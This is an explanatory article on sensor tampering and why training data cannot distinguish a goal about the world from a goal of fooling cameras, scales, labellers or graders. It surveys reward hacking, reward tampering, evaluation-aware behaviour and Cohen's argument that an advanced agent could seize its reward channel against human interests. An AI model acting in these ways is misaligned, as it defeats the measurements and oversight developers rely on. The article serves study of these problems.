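# Sensor tampering and training signals: why data from cameras, scales and human labels cannot rule out a goal of fooling them

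## What does it mean to fool a training signal?

Sensor tampering occurs when a machine-learning system makes the instruments that measure its success indicate a success that has not happened. These instruments can be cameras, scales, software tests, or people whose judgements developers use to score the system. Sensor tampering is a concern in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers can seldom feed the result they want into a training process, so they use measurements of it.

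In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how one might train a system to put food in a room. The trainers could place various objects on a scale in front of a camera, record both readings, and have people label the readings from food as good and all others as bad. Or a person in the room could press a button whenever food is there, and the system would get a reward for each press. Now suppose the system can produce an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person. The scale and camera readings would match those of food, and the person would press the button, but there would be no food in the room. As Taylor and colleagues put it, the training data "suggest, but do not precisely specify" the goal of putting food in the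 room, because nothing in the data distinguishes that strategy from the strategy of fooling everything that checks for food.

### What a training process receives

The labelled readings in the example are used for supervised learning. Developers pair each case, here an image and a weight, with the answer they want, "good" or "bad". A program with many adjustable numbers guesses the answer, and the training process computes how wrong the guess was and adjusts the numbers to make the next guess slightly less wrong. After many rounds, the program labels new cases well if they resemble the old ones.

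The button example comes from reinforcement learning, where the system isn't given correct answers to learn from. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking the mug.

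Today's large language models go through both, learning first from huge amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the several sources the reward can come from. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Another AI model can make the comparisons in place of people. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check what it returns.

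In all of these, the calculation uses only records of the thing being measured. The record of one training case with a sandwich contains an image, a weight and a label. If a replica produced the same image, weight and label, the record would be identical, and so would the adjustment to the system. Wang and colleagues write *r\** for the true objective, which nobody observes, and *r̃* for the proxy that developers build from annotations or checkers. They call the difference *r\** − *r̃* the proxy gap. If food counts as 1 and no food as 0, a real sandwich scores 1 on both. The replica scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective, a gap of −1, but training computes only the proxy.

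Here, "training signal" means whatever the training process uses to score behaviour, whether sensor readings, labels or rewards. The person who labels the images or presses the button counts as another sensor, because the system receives only the label or the press, not what the person saw or whether they judged it correctly.

### Goals about the world and goals about readings

An environmental goal is about the state of the world, such as there being food in the room, while a sensory goal is about readings, such as the camera, the scale and the button all indicating food. Taylor and colleagues grant that sensory goals can be useful stand-ins for environmental ones, but argue that the two are distinct. They would prefer a system that learns the environmental goal and so gives a low score to any plan for deceiving all the sensors at once. They use "goal" for any system that optimises some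 objective, without implying that the system has an inner life.

The presence of food is what statisticians call a latent variable, a fact that nobody observes directly but that causes what they do observe. Developers have to rely on its visible effects. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) point out that programmers check whether a function passes some test cases because they cannot check that it always behaves as intended, and that websites measure how long visitors stay instead of how satisfied they are. The paper defines measurement tampering as subverting several such measurements together so that a good outcome appears to have occurred when it has not. When every measurement indicates success, the paper calls the case a real positive if the success is real, as with the sandwich, and a fake positive if it is not, as with the replica.

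### Four routes to a false report

A replica is only one way to get the button pressed. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from an online reference work on alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, goes through the alternatives with a smaller meal. The designers want one apricot on a plate. The system receives video of the room, plus a reward signal from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot there. While the signal and the apricot go together, learning to produce the one is learning to produce the other. The page lists four ways for them to come apart:

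- The system makes cheap fake apricots that deceive the observer.
- It gains control of the physical button.
- It changes the relation between the button and the signal that the button is supposed to send.
- It gains control of the reward channel itself, so that the signal arrives whatever the button does.

Unlike the other cases, the fake apricot breaks nothing. The person looks honestly, the button works and the wire carries the signal correctly. If the system seizes the button, the person's judgement no longer matters, though everything after the button still works. Changing the relation between button and signal might mean rewiring the button so that "not pressed" arrives as "pressed". A system that controls the channel doesn't need an observer, a button or a plate.

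Arbital treats all four routes as one problem. The designers meant a real apricot to be the only effective way to produce the reward, but a sufficiently capable system has others. That diagnosis seems right, though the differences still matter to anyone building defences, because a locked cabinet around the button and an encrypted line behind it would obstruct three of the routes but not the use of a convincing piece of painted wax. This problem differs from attacks on sensors by outsiders, such as spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter, because here the trained system does the fooling.

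### Tampering and badly written objectives

Sensor tampering belongs to a wider class of behaviour, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

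In that episode, the instruments correctly measured the bottom face as high up, and the fault lay in the rule that turned height into reward. A designer who notices can close this loophole by adding a clause that requires the top face to be above the bottom one. The same approach can't solve the problem of the fake sandwich. Its readings match those of a real sandwich, so any rule that uses only those readings must score the two alike.

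*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds both kinds of failure into small grid-shaped test worlds. In the boat race, an agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It is meant to go round the track, but it can collect the same points by stepping on and off one arrow tile. In the tomato garden, the agent waters plants by walking over them, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, the bucket in effect goes over its head, and every plant looks watered while the real ones go on drying. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually wet.

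Leike and colleagues object to their own test by asking how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket cell is not a sprinkler. A device that watered the whole garden at once would produce the same view and the same reward, and the designers would be delighted with it. This objection is fair, and it raises the same issue as the sandwich problem.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text and tested language models in them without training them on the task. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, and GPT-4.1-mini showed a similar gap. A third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao call the gaps consistent with exploiting the observation channel, and the figures support little more than that. The maximum visible reward was roughly 55, and an agent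 that stayed in the bucket cell should come near it, so GPT-5-mini cannot have spent most of its time there. The prompts also left out what the task was and how the reward worked, so a model may have entered the bucket cell without any strategy.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes the distinction exact. In slightly simplified notation, the world is in a state *s*, the sensors turn it into an observation *o* = *f*(*s*), and a reward function turns the observation into a reward *r* = *g*(*o*). An agent can raise *r* without doing its task by changing *f*, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. It can also change *g*, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the reward. Or it can leave *f* and *g* alone and steer the world into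 a state for which *g* gives too high a reward, as the Lego arm did.

There is one grid world for each form of tampering, and in both the agent is meant to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. In one version, some tiles flip the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds. An agent that only maximises reward does best there by making both rewards positive and then collecting both objects. In the other version, the agent can paste fake diamonds onto its own view, and it gets the most reward by filling the view with them and then walking to the goal area.

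A camera with a photograph of a sandwich held in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so in that sense *f* has not changed. Everitt and colleagues address this difficulty by defining this kind of tampering as a change in the relation between the reading and the task-relevant features of the world that goes beyond the range the designers intended. Some change has to be allowed, because a robot changes this relation whenever it turns its head. Whether an act is tampering therefore depends partly on what the designers took a reading to stand for. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot, rewarded for minimising visible clutter, that hides things under tables. The robot has fooled the camera if the camera was there to measure tidiness, but if visible clutter was the whole specification, the readings are true and the objective is badly written.

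Papers define reward tampering differently. Everitt and colleagues include changes to the reward function and to its inputs, so tampering with sensors that feed a reward is a form of reward tampering. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses a narrower definition. It separates measurement tampering, which interferes with sensors or data collection, from reward tampering, which modifies the reward function or its calculation. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) also uses the narrower sense when it compares reward tampering to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary.

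*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting such behaviour in language models, reserves the term "reward tampering" for direct modification of the mechanism that computes the reward, such as replacing a grading function with one that always returns a pass. It classes altered tests as "evaluation gaming" and a patched test runner as "environment exploitation", although in each case a check reports an undeserved pass. Wang and colleagues put rewritten tests, reward tampering and tricks with camera angles into a single class. These definitions affect how one should interpret a reported rate, because a model with a low rate of reward tampering in the narrow sense may still often fool its training signal in other ways.

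The harm from tampering also depends on whether the altered part stays in use. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that repeatedly revise their own harness, the software around the model that runs and checks its work. A revision that corrupts a check can stay in place for later rounds, so the false gains compound.

All these definitions concern what a system does, and behaviour is weaker evidence about goals than it seems. An agent can learn to use a bucket by trial and error without having anything that amounts to a plan to deceive. Conversely, a system whose only goal concerns its sensor readings may never tamper with anything, because doing the real task can be easier. Taylor and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the system unplugs its camera and scale and connects itself to a simulated world with a sandwich in it. They remark that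 putting a real sandwich in the room would probably be less work, but they expect the simulation to become more likely when the task is very hard.

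## Why do the same training data fit both the intended goal and the fake?

As long as real sandwiches are the easiest way to get good readings, a system with an environmental goal and one with a sensory goal leave identical records. This is an example of underdetermination, in which two or more hypotheses fit all the data equally well but disagree on new cases. Whether more data would separate the hypotheses depends on which cases the data contain, and hardly at all on how many.

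### Ten thousand cases and one fake

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a learner's confidence in competing hypotheses. In its simplest form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by that of the second before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

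Two hypotheses could explain the labels in Taylor and colleagues' example. On the environmental hypothesis, a case gets the label "good" when there is food in the room. On the sensory hypothesis, it gets that label when the camera and scale readings match those of food. Suppose a learner starts 70% confident in the first and 30% in the second, so the prior odds are 7 to 3, and 1% of labels are random errors.

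Now the learner sees a real sandwich with the label "good". That label had a 99% chance under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99, or 1. The ratio is also 1 for a brick labelled "bad", and for a brick labelled "good" by accident, because that mistake had a 1% chance under both hypotheses. The ratios of independent cases multiply, so after 10,000 such cases the combined ratio is still 1 and the learner is still at 70%.

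A single fake sandwich changes this, because the two hypotheses predict different labels for it. Each row below starts again from 70%.

| Evidence | Probability if environmental | Probability if sensory | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cases, no fake | equal | equal | 1 | 70% |
| One fake, labelled "bad" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 99.6% |
| One fake, labelled "good" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1/99 | 2.3% |
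| The same, if the learner thinks such a fake fools the labeller 95% of the time | 0.941 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 69% |

In the third row the fake has fooled the labeller, and the learner becomes almost certain of the wrong hypothesis because it reasons correctly from a false assumption, that labels go wrong only through random slips. In the last row the learner allows for a fooled labeller, so even on the environmental hypothesis it expects the label "good" with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. The label is then almost no evidence either way. The learner avoids the false conclusion but gets no closer to the true one, and even this requires a sound model of human error.

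The 99.6% is still too high, because the labeller is a sensor too. A third hypothesis is that a case gets the label "good" whenever it looks good on the camera and the scale and to the labeller. When the labeller catches a fake, this hypothesis predicts "bad", just as the environmental one does. If the original 30% is split evenly between the two sensory hypotheses, one correctly labelled fake nearly eliminates the camera-and-scale version, but the learner's confidence in the environmental hypothesis rises only to about 82%, because the odds between it and the labeller version stay at 70 to 15. No label can count against the labeller version unless a lucky slip makes the label differ from the labeller's verdict.

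Neural networks are trained by reducing their error on the training data, not by updating the odds of a list of hypotheses. Two functions that give the same outputs on every training case have the same error, so training error can't distinguish them. More cases on which they agree may still affect which one the network learns, through inductive bias, the tendencies of a learning method that decide among hypotheses that fit equally well. But this effect comes from the learning method, and the extra cases are no evidence about which goal the trainers meant.

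### A toy problem in which the fakes come later

The data might lack fakes because the trainers were careless or, more troublingly, because the system could not yet make any. Arbital's page on environmental goals, which introduced the apricot on the plate, describes a small version of the second case that someone could program, though it calls this untested.

At each moment, latent variables *E*₁ to *Eₙ* describe the environment. *E*₁ is the one the designers care about, and it equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a percept *S*, a complicated function of the environment that represents the video. It also receives a reward *R*, a simple signal that depends on the environment and the agent's action *A*. The next state of the environment depends on the current state and *A*.

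During the first phase of training, the trainers clip the agent's actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for example, each number might have to stay between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits, only the first few variables, *E*₁ to *Eₘ*, can vary. The rest stay at zero, so *R* = *E*₁. Once the trainers lift the limits, some non-zero values of the remaining variables produce reward even when *E*₁ is 0, and this reward is easier to get than the reward for apricots.

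Let *E*₁ be 1 when there is a real apricot on the plate, let *E*₂ be 1 when there is a wax one, and let *R* be 1 whenever either variable is 1. In the first phase, while the limits hold, *E*₂ is always 0, so an agent that wants *E*₁ to be 1 and an agent that wants *R* to be 1 have reason to take exactly the same actions. Every training step therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two goals, which means it is not evidence for one over the other. Arbital predicts that an agent trained with current methods would learn to produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier options in the second, when the limits no longer hold.

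If training continues in the second phase, the data start to favor wax, as in the third row of the table. An agent that keeps fetching real apricots then gets less reward for its effort.

The page also rules out some easy solutions. Freezing the agent's learning after the first phase doesn't count, because the agent should use its wider range of actions to get real apricots more effectively. The problem also can't include a part of *S* that matches *E*₁ whatever the agent does, because an agent could then pass by optimising that part, and its success would depend on a guarantee that the real world doesn't offer. To be realistic, the problem must at some point let the agent do the equivalent of putting a television screen in front of the camera.

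### What unlimited data leave open

A longer clipped phase would not help, and a result in reward learning explains why in general terms. Reward learning means inferring a reward function from data, such as an expert's behaviour or people's comparisons of two courses of action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what an infinite supply of several kinds of data can reveal about the reward function.

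They treat a source of data as a function *f* that turns the true reward function *R*\* into data. A reasonable learner converges to some *R*′ for which *f*(*R*′) = *f*(*R*\*), but the data don't determine which one. Whether this matters depends on what the learned reward function is used for. If someone wants to use it to compute *g*, such as the best policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions), the data are good enough whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

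Some ambiguity passes this test. For example, if we assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′, the individual rewards change but the best policies stay the same in every environment. Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards.

Masking, which concerns steps the agent can't reach from any starting state, is more dangerous. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a learner who knows the exact total reward of every possible course of events learns nothing about the reward for these unreachable steps. In the clipped phase of the toy problem, putting a wax apricot on the plate is such a step. Its reward could be 0, 1 or a million, and the clipped data would be the same, however much of it we collected.

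This is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, since an agent never faces a choice about steps it can't reach. Most of the data sources in the paper are then good enough for computing an optimal policy. Problems arise when the environment changes, and the change doesn't have to be large. Suppose an action in training leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y. A learner whose data reveal only the average can't tell these reward functions apart, but if the action always leads to Y after deployment, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The paper proves more generally that if the data reveal no more than such averages, the learned reward is unconstrained wherever the effects of an action have changed.

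That theorem relies on allowing rewards to depend on an action's outcome and not just on the action, and the whole analysis assumes that the data come from the process the learner assumes. Human demonstrations seldom do, so the problem is worse in practice than the theorems imply. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same framework to learning from demonstrations, and again finds that several reward functions still fit the data in the limit of infinite data.

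### When the reward itself may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption, made so far, that the signal is accurate in every situation covered by training. In its model, each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The agent instead receives an observed reward *R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)), where *C* is a corruption function that can act differently in each state. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

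They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy would have collected in the same world. Their No Free Lunch theorem concerns a class 𝓜 of worlds in which rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. If 𝓜 allows every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then for any policy π, starting state *s*₀ and time *t*,

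Reg(𝓜, π, *s*₀, *t*) ≥ ½ max over π̌ of Reg(𝓜, π̌, *s*₀, *t*).

Here Reg(𝓜, …) is the regret in whichever world of the class is worst for the policy, and π̌ ranges over all policies. In words, the worst-case regret of any policy, including a learned one, is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, the true reward is 1 − *Ṙ*(*s*) instead of *Ṙ*(*s*), and the corruption function is *C*ₛ(1 − *x*) instead of *C*ₛ(*x*), which undoes the flip before corrupting the reward. The observed rewards are therefore identical, so the agent has the same experiences and acts the same way in both worlds. If it collects true reward *G* over *t* steps in the first world, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror world. Let *M* and *m* be the most and least true reward that any policy could collect in the first world. The agent's regret is then *M*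 − *G* in the first world and *G* − *m* in the mirror world. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. Choosing the world in which *M* − *m* is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes, and both show a reward of 1 per step. In one world, the shower reading is corrupt, so the cakes are worth 1 and the shower nothing. In the other, the reverse is true. A robot that spends all its time in one place loses 100 points in one of the two worlds. If it splits its time evenly, it loses 50 in either world, and no amount of experience can guarantee a smaller loss.

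The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about how its signal can go wrong, because the signal can't supply one. The paper calls the result "not surprising", because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. Someone who knows how showers and wiring work would give the mirror world almost no weight, and the theorem doesn't apply to a learner that can rule it out. It also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how often real signals mislead or predict that a trained system will tamper with anything.

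Weak assumptions don't always suffice either. Everitt and colleagues limited the number of corrupt states and made the environment easy, so that the agent can move freely between states, stay where it likes and find high true reward in many places. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. With *n* states that might be corrupt, their average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 when *n* is ten. This can happen with only two corrupt states, if the state the agent comes to prefer is really the worst and the one that looks worst is really the best. This is also a worst-case result, but it is more instructive than the previous one because the agent that treats observed reward as evidence is trying to maximise true reward and fails for lack of data. The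 paper also shows that cross-checking feedback can restore learning when corruption is limited.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) reduces the mirror worlds to a game with two buttons. For four rounds, a scorekeeper reports that one button earns a point and the other earns nothing. Then the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result, and the recorded history is identical in both cases. Like the correctly labelled fake in the table, one verified record of a later round's true result shows which explanation is right, because under the rules a scorekeeper that starts lying never stops.

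Nik Khah gave such records to three language models, which had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. They identified a lying scorekeeper in 93% to 100% of cases, but Qwen2.5-72B called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time even when nothing in the game had changed. These models are well behind current ones, and the ban on written reasoning limited them further, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The results do show that a learner can have decisive evidence and fail to use it properly, whereas the worked example assumed a perfect reasoner.

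### Two thermometers that pass every test

The arguments so far have been theoretical, and real data may be richer than toy worlds. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) examines whether equally accurate models, used as measuring instruments, measure the same thing. The paper calls a measurement stable if different legitimate outcomes of the same learning process give matching values for the same observation, in every context where the quantity keeps its meaning. Legitimate variation includes retraining on new data or using a different set of sensors.

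Two models can pass the usual tests and still disagree with each other systematically, because those tests evaluate each model separately. Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with known answers, calibration tests check whether its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, and robustness tests check how quickly it gets worse when conditions change.

The case study used a public air-quality data set with readings from several chemical sensors. Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer the temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors. Training used the first 60% of the time series and testing used the last 20%, with a gap between them. The two models had similar errors in both periods, were similarly calibrated, and lost similar amounts of accuracy as random noise was added to the inputs. But the difference between their predictions varied with the true temperature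 instead of scattering around zero. Žliobaitė interprets this to mean that the two models passed the same checks without measuring quite the same quantity.

The effect was small, with predictions differing by up to about 0.4 degrees when the typical error of either model was probably above one degree. Some disagreement was also expected because the two models used different sensors by design. The comparison covered only one data set and two very simple models, and it involved no attempt to fool a sensor. It supports the modest claim that good scores don't show which function a model has learned, but it doesn't show how large the difference might be in a bigger system.

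Stability across retrained models would be a poor test for fakes, because if every model had learned to recognise the look and weight of a sandwich, they would all agree that the replica was food. Žliobaitė acknowledges that models can agree without being accurate.

The paper also distinguishes two sources of instability that are easy to confuse in the sandwich example. In the first, the data could identify the quantity in principle, but the learning process still allows several answers. This happens when the trainer could have put a replica on the scale and labelled it correctly, but didn't. In the second, no learning procedure could recover the quantity, even from infinite data. This happens when the replica is so good that everyone who could label it gets it wrong.

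### Can anyone collect the missing cases?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two goals even though no ordinary case separates them. A model that tries to satisfy its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) behaves just like one that pursues the intended objective, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader by training copies of the model on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and others a grader that rewards honesty.

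One test used snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The model could finish the task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% after reading that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Behaviour that seemed to have another cause during training therefore depended on what the model read about the grader, and this dependence grew as training went on.

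Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wrong proxy can be corrected here in the usual way, by adding training cases in which the proxy and the real objective disagree. A model that correctly anticipates the grader also scores well on the new cases, so training has nothing to penalise. Such a model matches the third hypothesis in the worked example, which always follows the labeller's verdict.

In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) compare a policy that always obeys a rule with one that obeys it only where a violation would be noticed. Training never penalizes either policy for violations, and no training record shows how either behaves where violations go unnoticed. When an unnoticed violation is the only way to finish a task, the second policy earns more reward. They describe the cases that would distinguish the two policies as "not sparse but unobtainable",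 and liken the problem to what statisticians call data missing not at random, where the chance that a value is recorded depends on the value itself. The same is true of fake sandwiches, because the more convincing a fake is, the less likely it is to be recorded as a fake.

The claim that the same data fit both goals is partly true by definition. Baum and colleagues count a violation as noticed when the scoring registers it, so an experiment that recorded unnoticed violations would turn them into noticed ones. Trainers can still plant replicas and label them correctly, because they know what they made. Baum and colleagues answer that these cases only add to the violations that get noticed, and that a capable system may learn to tell planted cases from real ones. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't make the planted cases worthless. All learning involves inferring something about unseen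 cases from seen ones, and the practical question is whether the inference holds for fakes too good for the trainers to recognise.

Tests after training have the same limit. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a system can respond to signs that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests can't identify a single hypothesis about its aims, only a group of hypotheses that predict the same behaviour under the tests. To show that such systems are possible, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when its input openly signalled an evaluation. Its compliance was less reliable when the signal was only implicit. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the demonstration doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

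*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers a more hopeful framework called Aligned-PAC. Ordinary learning theory deals with how many examples a learner needs to do well on further examples of the same kind. Aligned-PAC deals with how many proxies a learner must see, each with its own examples, measure of error and acceptable level of error, to do well on a whole family of proxies, including unseen ones. It allows for guarantees, but they depend on assumptions about how the observed proxies relate to the unobserved ones. For the food in the room, that means an assumption about how the fakes people can recognise relate to the ones they can't, and people can't tell from the labels alone whether that assumption is true.

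## If the data do not decide, what does?

When two hypotheses fit every training case, something other than the training data has to determine which one the learner adopts. One candidate is inductive bias, which favours some hypotheses before any data arrive. The other is what the learner finds out later through its own actions. This second candidate is less safe than it sounds, because if a system unsure whether its goal is food or food-like readings runs an experiment to find out, the result tends to favour the readings.

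### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make this argument with an imaginary magic box that correctly reports how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, so there is no flawed measurement at the source and no labeller to fool. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and a reinforcement learning agent gets the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

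After a while the agent has a long record of rewards. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models that would explain the record equally well. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, named for being closer to the agent's own computation, the reward equals the number the camera records. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always matched.

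The agent can test the models with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent puts a sheet with "0.9" written on it in front of the lens. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because the program reads whatever is in the image, so the distal model is wrong. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation, a site where academics explain their research, that the agent would then concentrate on maximising the number its camera records.

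In the worked example with the sandwiches, a fake labelled "good" pushed the learner towards the wrong hypothesis. Here the agent makes the fake itself, and it correctly concludes that reward follows the camera. The proximal model is wrong only as an account of what the designers meant, which the agent's experiment didn't test.

Two versions of the paper's abstract are in circulation. In the stronger one, an idealised agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The published one is conditional. "Given a few assumptions", Cohen and colleagues argue, the agent will face a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal. The conditional version fits the argument better, because an agent that tries the sheet of paper does tell the two models apart, but it can't get a result in favour of the box as long as the wiring stays the same.

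Whether the agent would run the test depends on how likely it thinks the proximal model is and how long it has left to benefit. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work, could get 1 per step by fooling the camera if the proximal model is true, and gives up 0.6 in total by stopping to test. If it assigns the proximal model a probability *p* and has *N* steps left, the expected gain from testing is 0.4*pN*, which exceeds the 0.6 it gives up when *N* is greater than 1.5/*p*. That threshold is 15 steps if *p* is 10%, and 1.5 billion steps if *p* is one in a billion.

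### Six assumptions, and the one that matters most

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and so recognises the value of information.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap.
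5. The actions open to it include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply only that the agent would prefer a high number on the camera to a high number on the box. Adding the other two implies that the agent would always have a use for more energy, to protect its camera from asteroids or meddling humans, and that people who needed the energy to grow food would not get it. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, because people would switch off an agent that visibly misbehaved, and it would lose its future reward. Good behaviour from today's systems is therefore poor evidence against the argument, and the argument is hard to test.

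Some of these assumptions can fail by design. Cohen has constructed an agent that violates the second, though he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it. The fourth fails for a myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would take up too much of the time it cares about.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, because it is about inductive bias and the agent's intelligence doesn't guarantee it. In Cohen's own counterexample, an agent only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on the result the computer reports. The agent would never spend time on the second model. But if an agent's work already requires it to understand computers and cameras, adding "and the reward comes from the camera"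 makes its model only slightly more complex.

A common way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the proximal model is 10 bits longer than the distal one, its prior probability is about a thousand times lower, and with the numbers above the test is worth running once the agent has about 1,500 steps left. If it is 30 bits longer, the agent needs about 1.6 billion steps left. The dispute about the third assumption is entirely about how many extra bits there are, and nobody has measured this for a real system.

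Designers could try to make the proximal model longer themselves. One of the interviewers suggested holding up numbers on sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those numbers don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent through some channel, such as a button that cancels a reward. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly longer but still fits all the data. Enough additions like this might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, even though the data would still not contradict it. Cohen would like to see people investigate this approach.

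### Does reward become the goal at all?

The magic-box agent chooses actions by predicting reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on the website TurnTrout, the alignment researcher Alex Turner denies that trained systems generally work this way. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a human reward optimizer would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza.

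Turner's argument mostly concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which don't build a model of the environment. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the training process changes the network after an action *a* in situation *s* by

Δθ = α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α is a step size, and the last term is the direction of change that makes *a* more likely in *s*. The reward *R* only sets the size and sign of the change. The network doesn't have to represent *R* or even receive it as an input. The formula also applies only to actions the agent has taken, so if the agent never puts paper in front of the camera, training never makes that more likely.

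In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever was producing the behaviour, which is presumably something about seeing trash and grabbing it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its own network. Why would it seize the button? Its decisions come from computations about trash, and pressing the button for its own sake would turn it into a robot that no longer cleans up. A robot that cares about trash has a reason to stay away. (Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, points out that it might still want to control the button to protect its values, so the trainer could lose the button either way.)

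One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. The underdetermination argument therefore applies to reward too, and people who worry about fake sandwiches can't assume that the data favour either food or reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly don't pursue it for its own sake.

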